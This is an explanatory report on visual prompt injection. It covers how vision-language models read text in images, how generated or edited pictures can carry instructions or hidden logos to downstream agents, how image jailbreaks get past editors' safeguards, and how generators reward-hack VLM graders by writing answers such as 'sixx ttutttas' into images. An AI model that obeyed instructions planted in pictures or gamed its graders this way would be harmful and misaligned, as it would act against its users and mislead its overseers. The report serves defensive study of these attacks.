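# Generated images as carriers of instructions to AI agents that read them

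## What is the risk, and which systems does it concern?

Visual prompt injection steers an AI model through a picture. The model treats words or marks in the picture as an instruction and follows it, although its user did not ask for this. The picture may itself be AI-generated, since AI models now make and edit pictures that other AI models read. Some of the models that read them can also take actions, such as filling a shopping basket, sending a message or changing a file. An instruction in such a picture may therefore lead to an action that no authorized person requested.

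These systems combine several kinds of model. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. An image generator makes an image from a text description, and an image editor makes a new image from an existing one and a text request. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) adds planning, memory and a degree of autonomy to this description. A downstream model is one that receives another model's output. The payload is the words or marks in an image that are meant to influence the model reading it.

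### How a model reads a picture

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. For the model to handle pictures, developers must turn pixels into the same kind of vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this for a model named LLaVA, and many later models follow the same general design.

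A vision encoder, a network already trained to summarise images, divides the image into small squares called patches and returns a set of feature vectors, Z. A matrix W then converts these into visual tokens, H = W · Z, each with as many entries as a word's embedding. This lets an ordinary language model process the visual tokens and the user's words together. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the combined input as X = [v₁, …, vₙ, t₁, …, tₘ], with image vectors first and text vectors after them. All of X passes through the same attention layers, in which each position can draw on information from others.

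According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder of Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096. Averaging neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each standing for a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Other models compress less. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a merger that turns each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision*, the company counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels for several of its models, so an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 1,024 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* multiplies this by 1.2 to get 1,229 input tokens.

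In this design, the letters on a label or street sign reach the language model through the visual tokens that cover them, with no separate step that transcribes them as text. The model has learned in training to recognize words in these tokens and to use what it finds. Liu and colleagues tuned LLaVA on 158,000 examples to raise p(answer | image, instruction), the probability of the right answer given the image and the user's request. The answer is conditioned on both, so anything in either may change it. For the first question of a conversation, they put the image before or after the user's words at random, so the order had no fixed meaning.

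### Why the picture's words are not marked as data

Older software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database, for example, receives a customer's name through a channel whose contents it never runs as commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", a prediction from everything that came before. The article is about text, but its argument also applies to pictures because of the combined sequence X. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token".

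A model may still be able to tell a picture from a sentence. Qwen3.5, for example, keeps two-dimensional coordinates for its visual tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). But a coordinate only locates a word in the picture, and the conversion from pixels to vectors doesn't supply information about whether anyone should obey that word.

Developers label each message in a conversation with a role, such as developer, user or tool, and train the model to rank instructions by role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives images and tool outputs "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. This creates a trust boundary between sources allowed to give an agent orders and sources that only supply information. The boundary depends on the model's training, though, and OpenAI says its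 production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

In the examples in its developer guide, OpenAI puts the picture and the user's question in the same user message. The role label therefore gives both the same authority, and the model has to apply the rule about images within the message. Role labels may also matter less than developers hope. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the language models it tested identify who is speaking largely by the style of the text, not by its label. The tests used only text, so the finding applies to pictures by analogy.

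Someone who photographs a handwritten grocery list and asks an agent to order the items wants the agent to act on the words in the picture. Training a model never to act on such words would be easier, but it would make the model much less useful. The *Model Spec* allows such requests by letting users delegate authority to an image. The model then has to judge how far that authority extends, and it can get this wrong.

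### Where one model's picture becomes another's input

Online shops are the clearest example. eBay's *Background Enhancement Tool Turns Any Photo Into a Studio-Quality Product Image* describes a feature that cuts the item out of a seller's photo and places it in a scene made by the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Another eBay tool writes listing details from a photo of the item. On the buyer's side, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google had already turned vision-language models into shopping agents, called Operator and Project Mariner. If a seller retouches a photo and posts the listing, a buyer's agent can open the page without any company having planned the connection.

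Sometimes a single product both generates the image and reads it. In OpenAI's scheme, image generation is a tool, like web browsing. The assistant calls it, the result returns to the conversation as a new message, and the assistant runs again with that message in context. Image generation is also becoming part of shopping. OpenAI's *Versionsinformation* (2026), the Swedish edition of its release notes, announced on 1 October 2026 that shoppers in ChatGPT can upload a selfie and get a generated picture of themselves in a garment.

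Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) built such a loop on purpose in *Visual Persuasion*. An image editor altered pictures of products, houses, job candidates and hotels, a vision-language model judged the results, and the judge's comments became the next editing request. The edits significantly shifted the choices of nine leading vision-language models. They changed things like lighting, background and framing, without adding any instructions, and they also shifted the choices of 154 human participants. A shifted choice is therefore not by itself evidence that a picture contains a hidden instruction.

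### Injection, misreading and jailbreaks

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in the material it is working on, against its user's wishes. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the applicant never touches the recruiter's system. In direct injection, Chhabra and colleagues explain, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the prompt to override the developer's. Visual prompt injection is prompt injection delivered through an image, and it is indirect when the image reaches an agent from another model.

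People often confuse visual prompt injection with the typographic attack, in which text in an image makes a model misjudge what the image shows. If a model sees a card reading "pears" in a bowl of apples and reports pears, it has misidentified the fruit but hasn't followed an instruction. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier studies often call visual prompt injections typographic attacks. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, distinguish single printed words from printed instructions, but they treat the instructions as a more sophisticated form of typography.

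Cheng and colleagues asked models about the category, colour, number or size of objects in pictures that included a printed instruction to give a particular answer. If a model named the wrong colour, it could have been obeying the instruction or misperceiving the object, and the reply alone may not show which. An instruction to do something unrelated to describing the picture is a clearer test of whether a model follows instructions in images.

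In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, trying to get round the model's safety training to obtain output that the developer has forbidden. In visual prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Jailbreaks can also be carried by images. *Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on models that accept images, lists several that are, but it treats jailbreaks, prompt injection and false judgements as separate goals. Because of these differences, a figure for one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other.

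### Five stages from picture to action

An instruction has to get through five stages before it has any effect, as this invented example shows. A seller photographs a teapot on a shelf that also happens to hold a small card with a written request for the reader to add gift wrapping to every order. The marketplace's image editor retouches the photo. Meanwhile, a buyer has told a shopping agent to find and order a blue teapot at a good price.

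1. **The payload enters the image.** In this case the card is already in the seller's photo. It could also appear later, if the editor drew a card of its own into the new background.
2. **It survives processing.** The editor may remove the card along with the old background, smear its letters or redraw them. The marketplace may then shrink the photo, and the agent's own software may shrink it again. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a picture of 1800 × 2400 pixels exceeds the model's limit of 1,536 patches and goes down to 1056 × 1408.
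3. **The downstream model reads it.** Enough of the lettering comes through for the agent to make out the line. Had the buyer asked what the card said, the agent could have answered.
4. **The model obeys it.** The agent takes the line as part of its job and plans to add gift wrapping. An agent that reads without obeying would ignore the card, or perhaps mention it to the buyer.
5. **An action follows.** The agent ticks the box and pays. If it has no access to the checkout, or if the buyer must approve the final order and notices the extra charge, the plan comes to nothing.

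The chance of the whole chain is a product of conditional chances:

P(action) = P(enters) × P(survives, if it entered) × P(read, if it survived) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(carried out, if obeyed)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an attack has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages. It would succeed about 33% of the time. If four stages were certain but only one card in ten survived retouching, it would succeed 10% of the time, even if the agent always obeyed. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was reached, therefore means little unless we know which stages the trials included. In their tests of vision-language models, Cheng and colleagues printed the text onto the image themselves and counted a success only when the model's answer matched the target exactly. Their results are evidence only about reading and obeying, because the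 text was certain to be in the image, nobody edited the image afterwards, and the model had no tools to act with.

Image editors complicate the second stage because they also process the picture. Cheng and colleagues also gave image editors pictures with printed instructions and measured whether the meaning of the words showed up in the new image. An editor might act on the card in the teapot photo by drawing wrapping paper around the pot before the shopping agent sees the picture, and the words may then never reach the agent.

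### Who put it there

An outsider is the obvious suspect. The seller might have placed the card deliberately, or a supplier might have sent the seller a photo with the card already in it. Outsiders can also influence an image generator's text requests if the operator builds them from product descriptions that strangers wrote. A slower method is to plant material in the training data so that the model learns a false association. Fan and colleagues list training data among the weak points of models that handle images. A teapot seller is more likely to be a black-box attacker, with access only to a model's inputs and outputs, than a white-box attacker, who has access to its internals.

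The operator of the generator or editor has more control over the pictures than any outsider, because it chooses the model, can add its own text to every request and can alter every picture before delivering it. If the marketplace earned money on gift wrapping, it could have its editor place the card in thousands of photos without the sellers' knowledge. The buyer's agent might not be able to tell from the finished picture whether the seller or the marketplace had added the card.

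The instruction may also be accidental. Shops are full of signs that tell people to do things, so an editor that has to produce a cosy shop interior may well draw one. Calling the card a "payload" is then a stretch, since no one intended it for a machine, but the agent could still add the wrapping. The *Model Spec* warns of "malicious or accidental instructions" in untrusted content. Chhabra and colleagues also distinguish unintentional injection from the deliberate kind, though their cases are badly worded requests and long conversations that drift, not pictures. The remedies differ with the source, because banning sellers who plant cards doesn't stop a marketplace's own editor from drawing them.

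## How do words or marks get into an image that a model makes?

In the teapot example, the card was already in the seller's photo when the marketplace's editor received it. Text in a source picture is the most direct way for words to reach a generated image. Whoever runs the generator can also plant a mark in its output. And a generator can learn during training to add unwanted writing to its pictures because the writing earns a better score from the model that grades it. Researchers have run controlled experiments on source text and planted marks, but the evidence for writing learned in training is mostly examples that developers came across in their own work.

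### Text in the source picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. At each step, a description of the wanted picture guides what the model removes. In many of the generators researchers have tested, this description comes from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so a photo of a hat and the word "hat" end up close together in that space.

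CLIP also responds to printed words. If someone prints "hat" across a portrait, the portrait's vector moves closer to the vectors for hats, and a generator that works from this vector becomes more likely to draw one. The vector doesn't separately record whether "hat" came from an object or from lettering.

In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect using a dataset of 37,000 pictures, which they built by adding text to 1,000 celebrity portraits. In their main test, they asked four generators to restyle the portraits as faded film photographs, a request unrelated to hats. One generator was UnCLIP, the design behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The other three were Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev, each with a version of IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a diffusion model take a picture as part of its prompt.

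To measure the influence of the printed word, they used CLIPScore, which compares a picture with a piece of text through CLIP's own vectors. In its common form it is

CLIPScore = 100 × cos(v_image, v_text)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice the scores stay within a narrow band. Pictures made from clean portraits, with no request for a hat, scored between about 16.6 and 18.0 against the word "hat", so the useful figure is how far a score rises above that baseline.

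Nouns had the strongest effect. Averaged over the four generators, the score rose by 5.24 points for "hat", 4.41 for "flower" and 6.19 for "glasses". For the three adjectives and three verbs in the test, such as "tired" and "scream", the average rises were between 1.04 and 2.06 points. This is probably because the generator can add the object a noun names to the picture, but has to change an existing face to show "tired".

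In their 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues replaced the single words with whole printed instructions. The part of their dataset that concerns image generators has 25,000 pictures, again based on celebrity portraits. The user's request was either the film restyling or a full-body pose on a stage, while the text in the picture asked for one of six changes to the person, such as a hat or glasses. They tested the same four generators, so it is possible to set the results for "hat" beside those for the single word:

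| Generator | Instruction test: clean picture | Instruction test: with printed instruction | Word test: clean picture | Word test: with printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLIP (DALL-E 2) | 16.79 | 23.57 | 17.23 | 23.82 |
| IP-Adapter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.33 | 21.94 | 16.56 | 21.93 |
| IP-Adapter, Stable Diffusion XL | 17.27 | 22.78 | 17.68 | 21.91 |
| IP-Adapter, FLUX.1-dev | 17.41 | 23.09 | 17.98 | 22.76 |

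A full instruction to add a hat moved the pictures about as far as the word "hat" alone. Small differences between the columns mean little, because the researchers printed the text differently in the two tests and averaged over different requests. But if the generators had been following the instruction, one would expect it to have a clearly larger effect than the single noun. The simpler explanation is that the meaning of "hat" entered the vector and the rest of the sentence had little effect.

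The instruction test uses one clean score per generator for all six targets, whereas the word test has a separate clean score for each word. The two scores are close for "hat", so that result holds, but they differ for "glasses". With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the "glasses" score in the instruction test went from 16.33 to 16.55, which looks like no effect. But the clean score for "glasses" in the word test was only about 14.4, so the shared baseline probably hides a real rise.

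CLIP responds to lettering as well as to objects, so a generated picture could get a higher CLIPScore against "hat" either because it shows a hat or because the printed word is still in it. An agent would have text to read only in the second case. The score alone can't distinguish the two cases, so it is stronger evidence that the source text influenced the new picture than that any of the text remains in it.

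Cheng and colleagues also tried commercial systems. Pictures from GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina were visibly affected, and here the full instruction did have more influence than the single word. This suggests, though only from example pictures, that these systems were responding to the whole sentence and not just to a noun in it. Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted, so the weakness is not universal, but the study reports this in a single sentence without scores, which gives little idea of how reliable the resistance is. Adding a request to ignore text in the picture made little difference to the four open generators.

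### Editors that take requests from the picture

Newer image editors pick up the meaning of stray words in a picture, and some also accept a request that appears only there. Their developers want users to be able to circle an object or draw an arrow and write what should change. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* by putting the whole request into the image as words and marks and leaving the text field empty.

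Their benchmark has 1,054 such pictures, each with a request for an edit that a developer would want its model to refuse, such as removing a copyright watermark. The requests got past the models' safeguards in 85.7% of cases on average, with rates of 97.5% for Alibaba's online Qwen-Image-Edit, 94.1% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, 80.9% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. On a subset of the benchmark, Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 rejected most of the same requests when they were given as text. Hou and colleagues conclude that developers have built their safeguards mainly around written prompts.

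A request that gets past an editor's safeguard may still produce a blurred or meaningless picture. Counting only edits that a vision-language model judged valid, the figures were 87.7% for Qwen-Image-Edit, 86.3% for Seedream 4.5, 79.1% for Nano Banana Pro and 63.0% for GPT Image 1.5. These figures are more relevant to the teapot because they indicate how often an editor understood the request in the picture and acted on it.

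These numbers are for a jailbreak, though, and the text field was empty, so the request in the picture was the only one. A marketplace that retouches a seller's photo sends its own request with it, and its editor may follow either one or combine them. Cheng and colleagues did test competing requests, but on older generators that work through CLIP. It is therefore still unknown how often a recent editor would follow a card in a photo against a clear written request. Hou and colleagues do show that recent editors can treat writing in a picture as a request, which the results for the older generators didn't show.

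An editor can also leave the words exactly as they were, and its training may encourage this. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report on a recent model that both generates and edits, gives the reward that its developers used to train the editing:

r_edit = r_P × (0.4 + 0.4 r_C + 0.2 r_Q)

Here r_P scores how well the picture follows the request, r_C its consistency and r_Q its visual quality, each between 0 and 1. Consistency in editing usually means leaving alone whatever the user didn't ask to change. A perfect edit earns 1.0, and an otherwise perfect edit with a consistency of 0.5 earns 0.8. Training an editor this way favors keeping the seller's card when the request is only to brighten the teapot, but not when the request is to replace the whole background.

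### Marks planted by whoever supplies the generator

Some operators of image generators mark every picture for honest reasons. Google's SynthID embeds a signal that people can't see, so that a matching detector can later recognize the picture as generated. The signal isn't supposed to affect other models. By contrast, *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) tests a faint mark meant to change what another company's model would draw.

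People often make a picture with one model and refine it with another. In one example, a user asks an image service for a dog and gets a picture that looks normal but has a Mercedes-Benz logo hidden in the dark background, at a contrast too low to notice. The user then gives the picture to a well-known image-editing model and asks for the dog to drive a car. The editing model draws a Mercedes, although the user never mentioned a brand.

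Sun and colleagues studied two ways for an attacker to arrange this. In one, the attacker runs a cheap or free image service and can alter the user's incoming request and the outgoing picture, but can't control later editing. In the other, the attacker fine-tunes an open image generator to hide the logo by itself, then publishes the altered model. Victims download the model and run it on their own computers, where the attacker doesn't see their requests or pictures, so this method also reaches people who avoid online services for safety.

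Both experiments used FLUX.1-dev to generate images. The editors were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, which the researchers used as ordinary customers. The six logos were those of Apple, Mercedes-Benz, Chanel and McDonald's, plus a flower and a Mount Fuji design that the researchers drew themselves. For each logo, they picked 100 pairs of requests, one to generate an image and one to edit it, from the existing HQ-Edit dataset. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, then checked whether the logo was visible on the relevant object in the edited image.

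| What the figure counts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Image 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs the service: logo appears after editing | 52.3% | 36.5% | 44.4% |
| Compromised model, logo successfully hidden: logo appears after editing | 44.2% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| The same, counting only logos too faint to notice before editing | 31.2% | 33.2% | 32.2% |

Without an attack, a logo appeared in 2.7% of the edited pictures on average. That comparison rules out that the editors were simply adding famous logos anyway, though Apple's logo did appear without an attack more often than the others.

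The editors drew the logo about equally often whether a dishonest service or a compromised model had put it in the picture (44.4% against 43.7%). The compromised model's headline figure is lower, at 32.2%, because Sun and colleagues discounted cases where its logo was too visible, using a standard estimate of the smallest difference that an average viewer notices. The dishonest service had exact control over the contrast, and at the level used for the 44.4% figure, all six logos stayed below that threshold.

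The figures for the compromised model also leave out the pictures in which it failed to hide a logo at all. For a picture chosen at random from its output,

P(logo appears) = P(logo hidden) × P(logo appears, if hidden)

Hypothetically, if such a model hid its logo in only half of its pictures, the 43.7% would fall to about 22%. The service doesn't have this problem because it stamps the logo on the finished picture.

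### Why the next request mattered

Sun and colleagues hid the Mercedes-Benz logo in 100 pictures and asked Gemini to add different objects. The logo appeared in 45% of the results when the request was for a car, but in 4% when it was for a bag. Across the six kinds of object they tried, the logo appeared more often when the request was closer to it in meaning, as measured by the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the request and the logo.

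According to Sun and colleagues, the editor reads the whole picture and redraws all of it, even for a small change, so a faint pattern in the background is part of its input. A request for "a car" doesn't specify the make, so if the pattern suggests one, the editor may treat it as part of what the user wanted. A car maker's badge doesn't help fill in the details missing from a request for a bag. The researchers' own designs appeared less often than the famous logos, perhaps because the famous ones appeared on products many times in the editors' training data.

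The 44.4% applies only to editing requests that suited each logo, which Sun and colleagues selected by having a language model filter the dataset for relevance, so it is not the chance that any edit of any doctored picture will bring out the logo. A user who receives an image with the hidden Mercedes badge and asks for a mountain or a burger would mostly see nothing unusual. This may be enough for an advertiser, since the people who ask for cars are the ones it wants to reach. The source is also hard to trace, because the brand first becomes visible in the output of an editor that had no part in planting it, perhaps long after the user left the service that did.

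The experiment shows that a mark, in this case a logo, can pass from one company's image generator through another company's image editor and come out more visible. The result is less promising for an attacker who wants to give orders to an agent. It doesn't show any model obeying an instruction, because the logo contained none and no model in the test had tools.

A sentence may also be less likely than a logo to appear intact in the generated image. Smaller logos came through less often. Among the compromised models, the one for Chanel hid its logo least reliably, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the intersecting lines in the design were the cause. A line of text has many small strokes, and the editor would have to redraw them all legibly without having been asked for text. The brands' familiarity also helped, whereas a sentence written for one particular agent would be unfamiliar. These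 points are inferred from the logo results, not tested on text, and a short, common phrase might do better than a long one.

An attacker can also use someone else's generator, without running a service or publishing a model. Sun and colleagues describe two earlier attacks of this kind. Silent Branding plants logos in training data, so that the resulting model adds them to its pictures. CachePoison exploits the way image services save time by reusing stored work from earlier, similar requests. Both attacks put the logo in the first picture, where the user may notice it. When Sun and colleagues tried Silent Branding with their six logos, it reproduced only Apple's and McDonald's, and it did so rarely and always visibly. They also built a cleaning step to counter their own attack, and it removed most of the hidden logos before editing.

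### A generator that wrote the answer

Text can also get into a picture without an attacker putting it there. Developers often finish a generator's training with reinforcement learning. The generator makes pictures, a reward function scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Having people score many thousands of pictures is slow and expensive, so a vision-language model often scores them instead.

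*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator and LLaVA as the grader. LLaVA described each picture in a short sentence, and a text-comparison measure called BERTScore calculated how closely the description matched the original prompt. That score was the reward, so no person had to look at the picture. For the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", the reward was high if LLaVA described a dolphin on a bike.

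The training rule treats the removal of noise as a series of decisions. Write c for the prompt, x_t for the partly noisy picture with t steps to go, x₀ for the finished picture and r for the reward. The simplest version of the rule changes the generator's parameters θ in the direction

E[ Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

The term with the logarithm is the direction that would make a given step more probable. Multiplying it by the reward increases the probability more for steps that lead to a high-scoring picture. The expression does not account for how the picture got its score.

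For many prompts this worked well. The untrained generator never produced the dolphin on a bike, but by the end of training the pictures matched their prompts much better. When Black and colleagues trained on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, however, the generator instead scored well with LLaVA by writing text that resembled the number. One picture shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

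This could happen because the researchers compared each reward with the average for the same prompt, so training reinforced pictures that scored better than the generator's other attempts, even if they were wrong. Suppose that none of the attempts at "six turtles" has six turtles, but one has some squiggles at the top that look a little like "six". If LLaVA then mentions six turtles in its description, that picture scores above average and training makes such squiggles more likely. In later rounds, squiggles that look more like the word score higher. Drawing exactly six turtles might earn the same reward, but an old generator that counts badly would rarely do so.

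This is a typographic attack that nobody planned. It matters for prompt injection because it shows that ordinary training can produce writing whose only function is to influence a model that reads the picture. The evidence is thin, since Black and colleagues present the turtles as an example in an appendix and don't report how often this happened. For their main results, they picked by hand the last version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate, and they wrote that no general method for preventing the problem existed.

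### Is this still happening?

Researchers call the general problem reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as doing better on an imperfect substitute for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. In the turtle case, the substitute was LLaVA's description and the goal was to draw the right number of turtles.

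A result similar to the turtles appeared two years later. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a method that searches during generation for a picture that a vision-language model will rate highly, without retraining the generator. For a prompt that asked for an analogue clock showing 4:45, the rating came from asking the vision-language model whether the clock showed that time. The search returned a clock with "4:45" written on its face. So a developer can end up with such text by selecting pictures that a model rates highly, even without training the generator on those ratings.

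The paper offers two remedies. The developer can reword the question to rule out the trick explicitly, or split it into several simpler questions and add up the answers. For the clock, the developer might ask about the position of each hand separately. Both remedies require someone to have anticipated the trick or seen it happen.

Similar failures can happen without any writing. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025), which also trains generators on a vision-language model's feedback, describes a case where the developers used a red line to show how thick a line should be. The generator sometimes made its own line red as well, so an instruction about one property affected another, much as the printed "hat" ended up in the portraits. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher, so the generator put people into scenes that didn't call for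 any. It also drifted towards an animation style.

The most systematic evidence suggests that training an image generator on a reward does not typically lead it to add writing. Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards: one that predicts human preference, one based on an object detector, one from a fine-tuned vision-language model, and the first two combined. The preference reward led to garish colours, and the other single rewards led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Under every reward, the generator produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Writing isn't among the patterns they describe.

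They then checked why the rewards failed to discourage distortion. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with an undistorted and a distorted picture for the same prompt, and checked which one each reward scored higher. With ties counted as half right, the preference reward was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs. A new reward that the researchers built to spot distortions reached 80%. Adding it to the training made the pictures more realistic, while combining the existing rewards had helped only partly.

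A generator exploits flaws in its reward, and writing misleading text in the image is one of several ways to do so. This should be most likely when the grader can read and the prompt asks for something easier to write than to draw, such as a number of objects or a clock time. Better generators might make it more or less likely. A generator that counts reliably gets less extra reward from writing "six" instead of drawing six objects, but it can also spell the word correctly if it does write it.

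### Judges that give marks for writing

Whether text in an image raises a generator's score depends on the model that judges the image. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* using 500 pictures they generated with DALL-E 3, many of them deliberately unlike the request that the judge would see. Eight vision-language models scored how well each picture matched its request, then scored it again after the researchers themselves had written the request across it.

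The average score rose for every judge in all five categories of picture, although the objects in the pictures were the same as before and the scores should not have changed. Depending on the category, the rise was 4.0% to 7.0% for GPT-4.1, 7.5% to 44.1% for GPT-4o, and 39.1% to 109.6% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, a later version of the grader that had miscounted the turtles. Some of the percentages are large because the original scores were low. GPT-4o's 44.1%, for example, was a rise from 1.14 to 1.64 points.

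Writing a request on the picture may raise the judge's score partly because the picture looks different, and not only because of what the words mean. Adding a plain black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 10.4% on average, compared with 5.8% for the written request. Drawing boxes around the objects had a very large effect on GPT-4o in some categories and lowered other judges' scores. But of all the changes tested, only the written request raised the score every time, which is hard to explain unless its content played some role. Warning the judge to disregard superficial changes barely reduced the effect.

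Hwang and colleagues showed that these judges reward writing, but they did not train a generator against them. The turtle and clock examples show that a generator or a search can find such a reward. This evidence doesn't establish how often that happens when a commercial generator is trained, which depends on what else the developer rewards.

Later work routinely checks for this weakness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge answers about pictures, includes a test that overlays the question or its keywords on the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks, from degraded images to computed changes in the pixels. Relatively simple attacks inflated the scores of all three types of judge in that study: those that derive a score from the probability of particular answer words, those that split the evaluation into detailed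 questions, and those that ask a model for a verdict directly. Splitting the question, one of the remedies suggested for the clock, is therefore not a general protection against a deliberate attacker, though it may still help against a generator that has arrived at one particular trick by chance.

Developers can also penalize the writing directly. *WeLM-Image* trains its generator on four rewards from vision-language models, one of which deals with text. Before training, its developers label each prompt by whether text could reasonably appear in the picture. If it couldn't, any visible text lowers the generator's reward. Under this rule, "sixx ttutttas" above a group of turtles would count as a mistake even if it wrongly raised the score for the number of animals.

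For prompts where text is plausible but optional, the rule is more lenient. The generator loses points for misspelled, illegible or nonsensical writing, but not for correct, legible text. The developers designed this rule to improve how text looks, and it is sensible for that purpose. But if the generator added a correctly spelled card about gift wrapping to a shop interior, this reward would not penalize the addition.

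## When does a model obey text in a picture, and when does it only read it?

If the gift-wrapping card is still legible after editing, the shopping agent may mistake the teapot for something the card mentions, read the card correctly and carry on with its task, or add the gift wrapping. Researchers who study these reactions usually give the model the finished picture directly, so their results cover only how the model reads the text and whether it obeys.

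### When a label changes what a model sees

In the earliest evidence, text in a picture led a model to misidentify what the picture showed. Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some individual units inside CLIP, a pair of networks that places pictures and texts in a shared space, responded both to a thing and to its written name. One unit reacted to photos of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". OpenAI, which developed CLIP, called the resulting errors typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, CLIP mistook an apple with a note reading "iPod" for an iPod.

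Goh and colleagues printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photos and counted how often the model's top answer changed to the matching category. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that "trash" changed the answer to a waste container in 95.4% of cases, and "shark" changed it to a great white shark in 62.2%. The lettering changed about 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these figures show how large the error can get, not how often an arbitrary word would cause it.

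*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on real handwriting. Nine people photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, producing 1,162 photos with 660 different object labels and 206 different words. The researchers made two edited copies of each photo, one with the writing covered in the note's own colour and one with the handwriting replaced by the same word in a computer font. The model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

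Handwriting lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type encoders by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's encoders fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, choosing the word on the note about two times in three. The LLaVA vision-language models tested all use this encoder, but LLaVA-1.6 scored 58.4% on the handwritten notes with 7 billion parameters and 84.9% with 34 billion. The larger language model apparently corrected much of the encoder's error. GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2.

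Size isn't the whole explanation, since Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.0% with 90 billion parameters. Training data also matters. One encoder design scored anywhere from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on which of ten datasets its developers had used. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one, but they saw no clear gain in robustness and overall performance fell.

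Most other studies print their text digitally, so the copies with a computer font help in judging their results. The vision-language models lost about as much accuracy to the font as to the handwriting. The CLIP-type encoders lost more to the font, 36 points on average, so studies that use printed text may overstate the problem for them.

### Finding the parts that respond to lettering

An encoder's layers contain attention heads, each of which lets one position in the picture collect information from the others. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for the heads that respond mainly to lettering. In a given head, position i collects

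o_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

where v_j is the information from patch j and A_ij is the share of attention that patch j receives. The researchers added text at known places in 1,280 photos. They then drew many random directions u in the space of each head's outputs, on the reasoning that some of these would happen to line up with whatever the head represents. Write V_j for the part of v_j that lies along u, F_i for the part of o_i that lies along u, and s_ij for the raw attention score from which the head calculates A_ij. The effect of a small change in that score is

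∂F_i / ∂s_ij = A_ij · (V_j − F_i)

A patch has a large effect when it receives a lot of attention and carries more of the direction u than the head collects overall. A head got a high score if the patches with the largest positive effects were mostly under the added text. The researchers examined the last fifth of the layers and picked the heads that stood out from the others in their layer.

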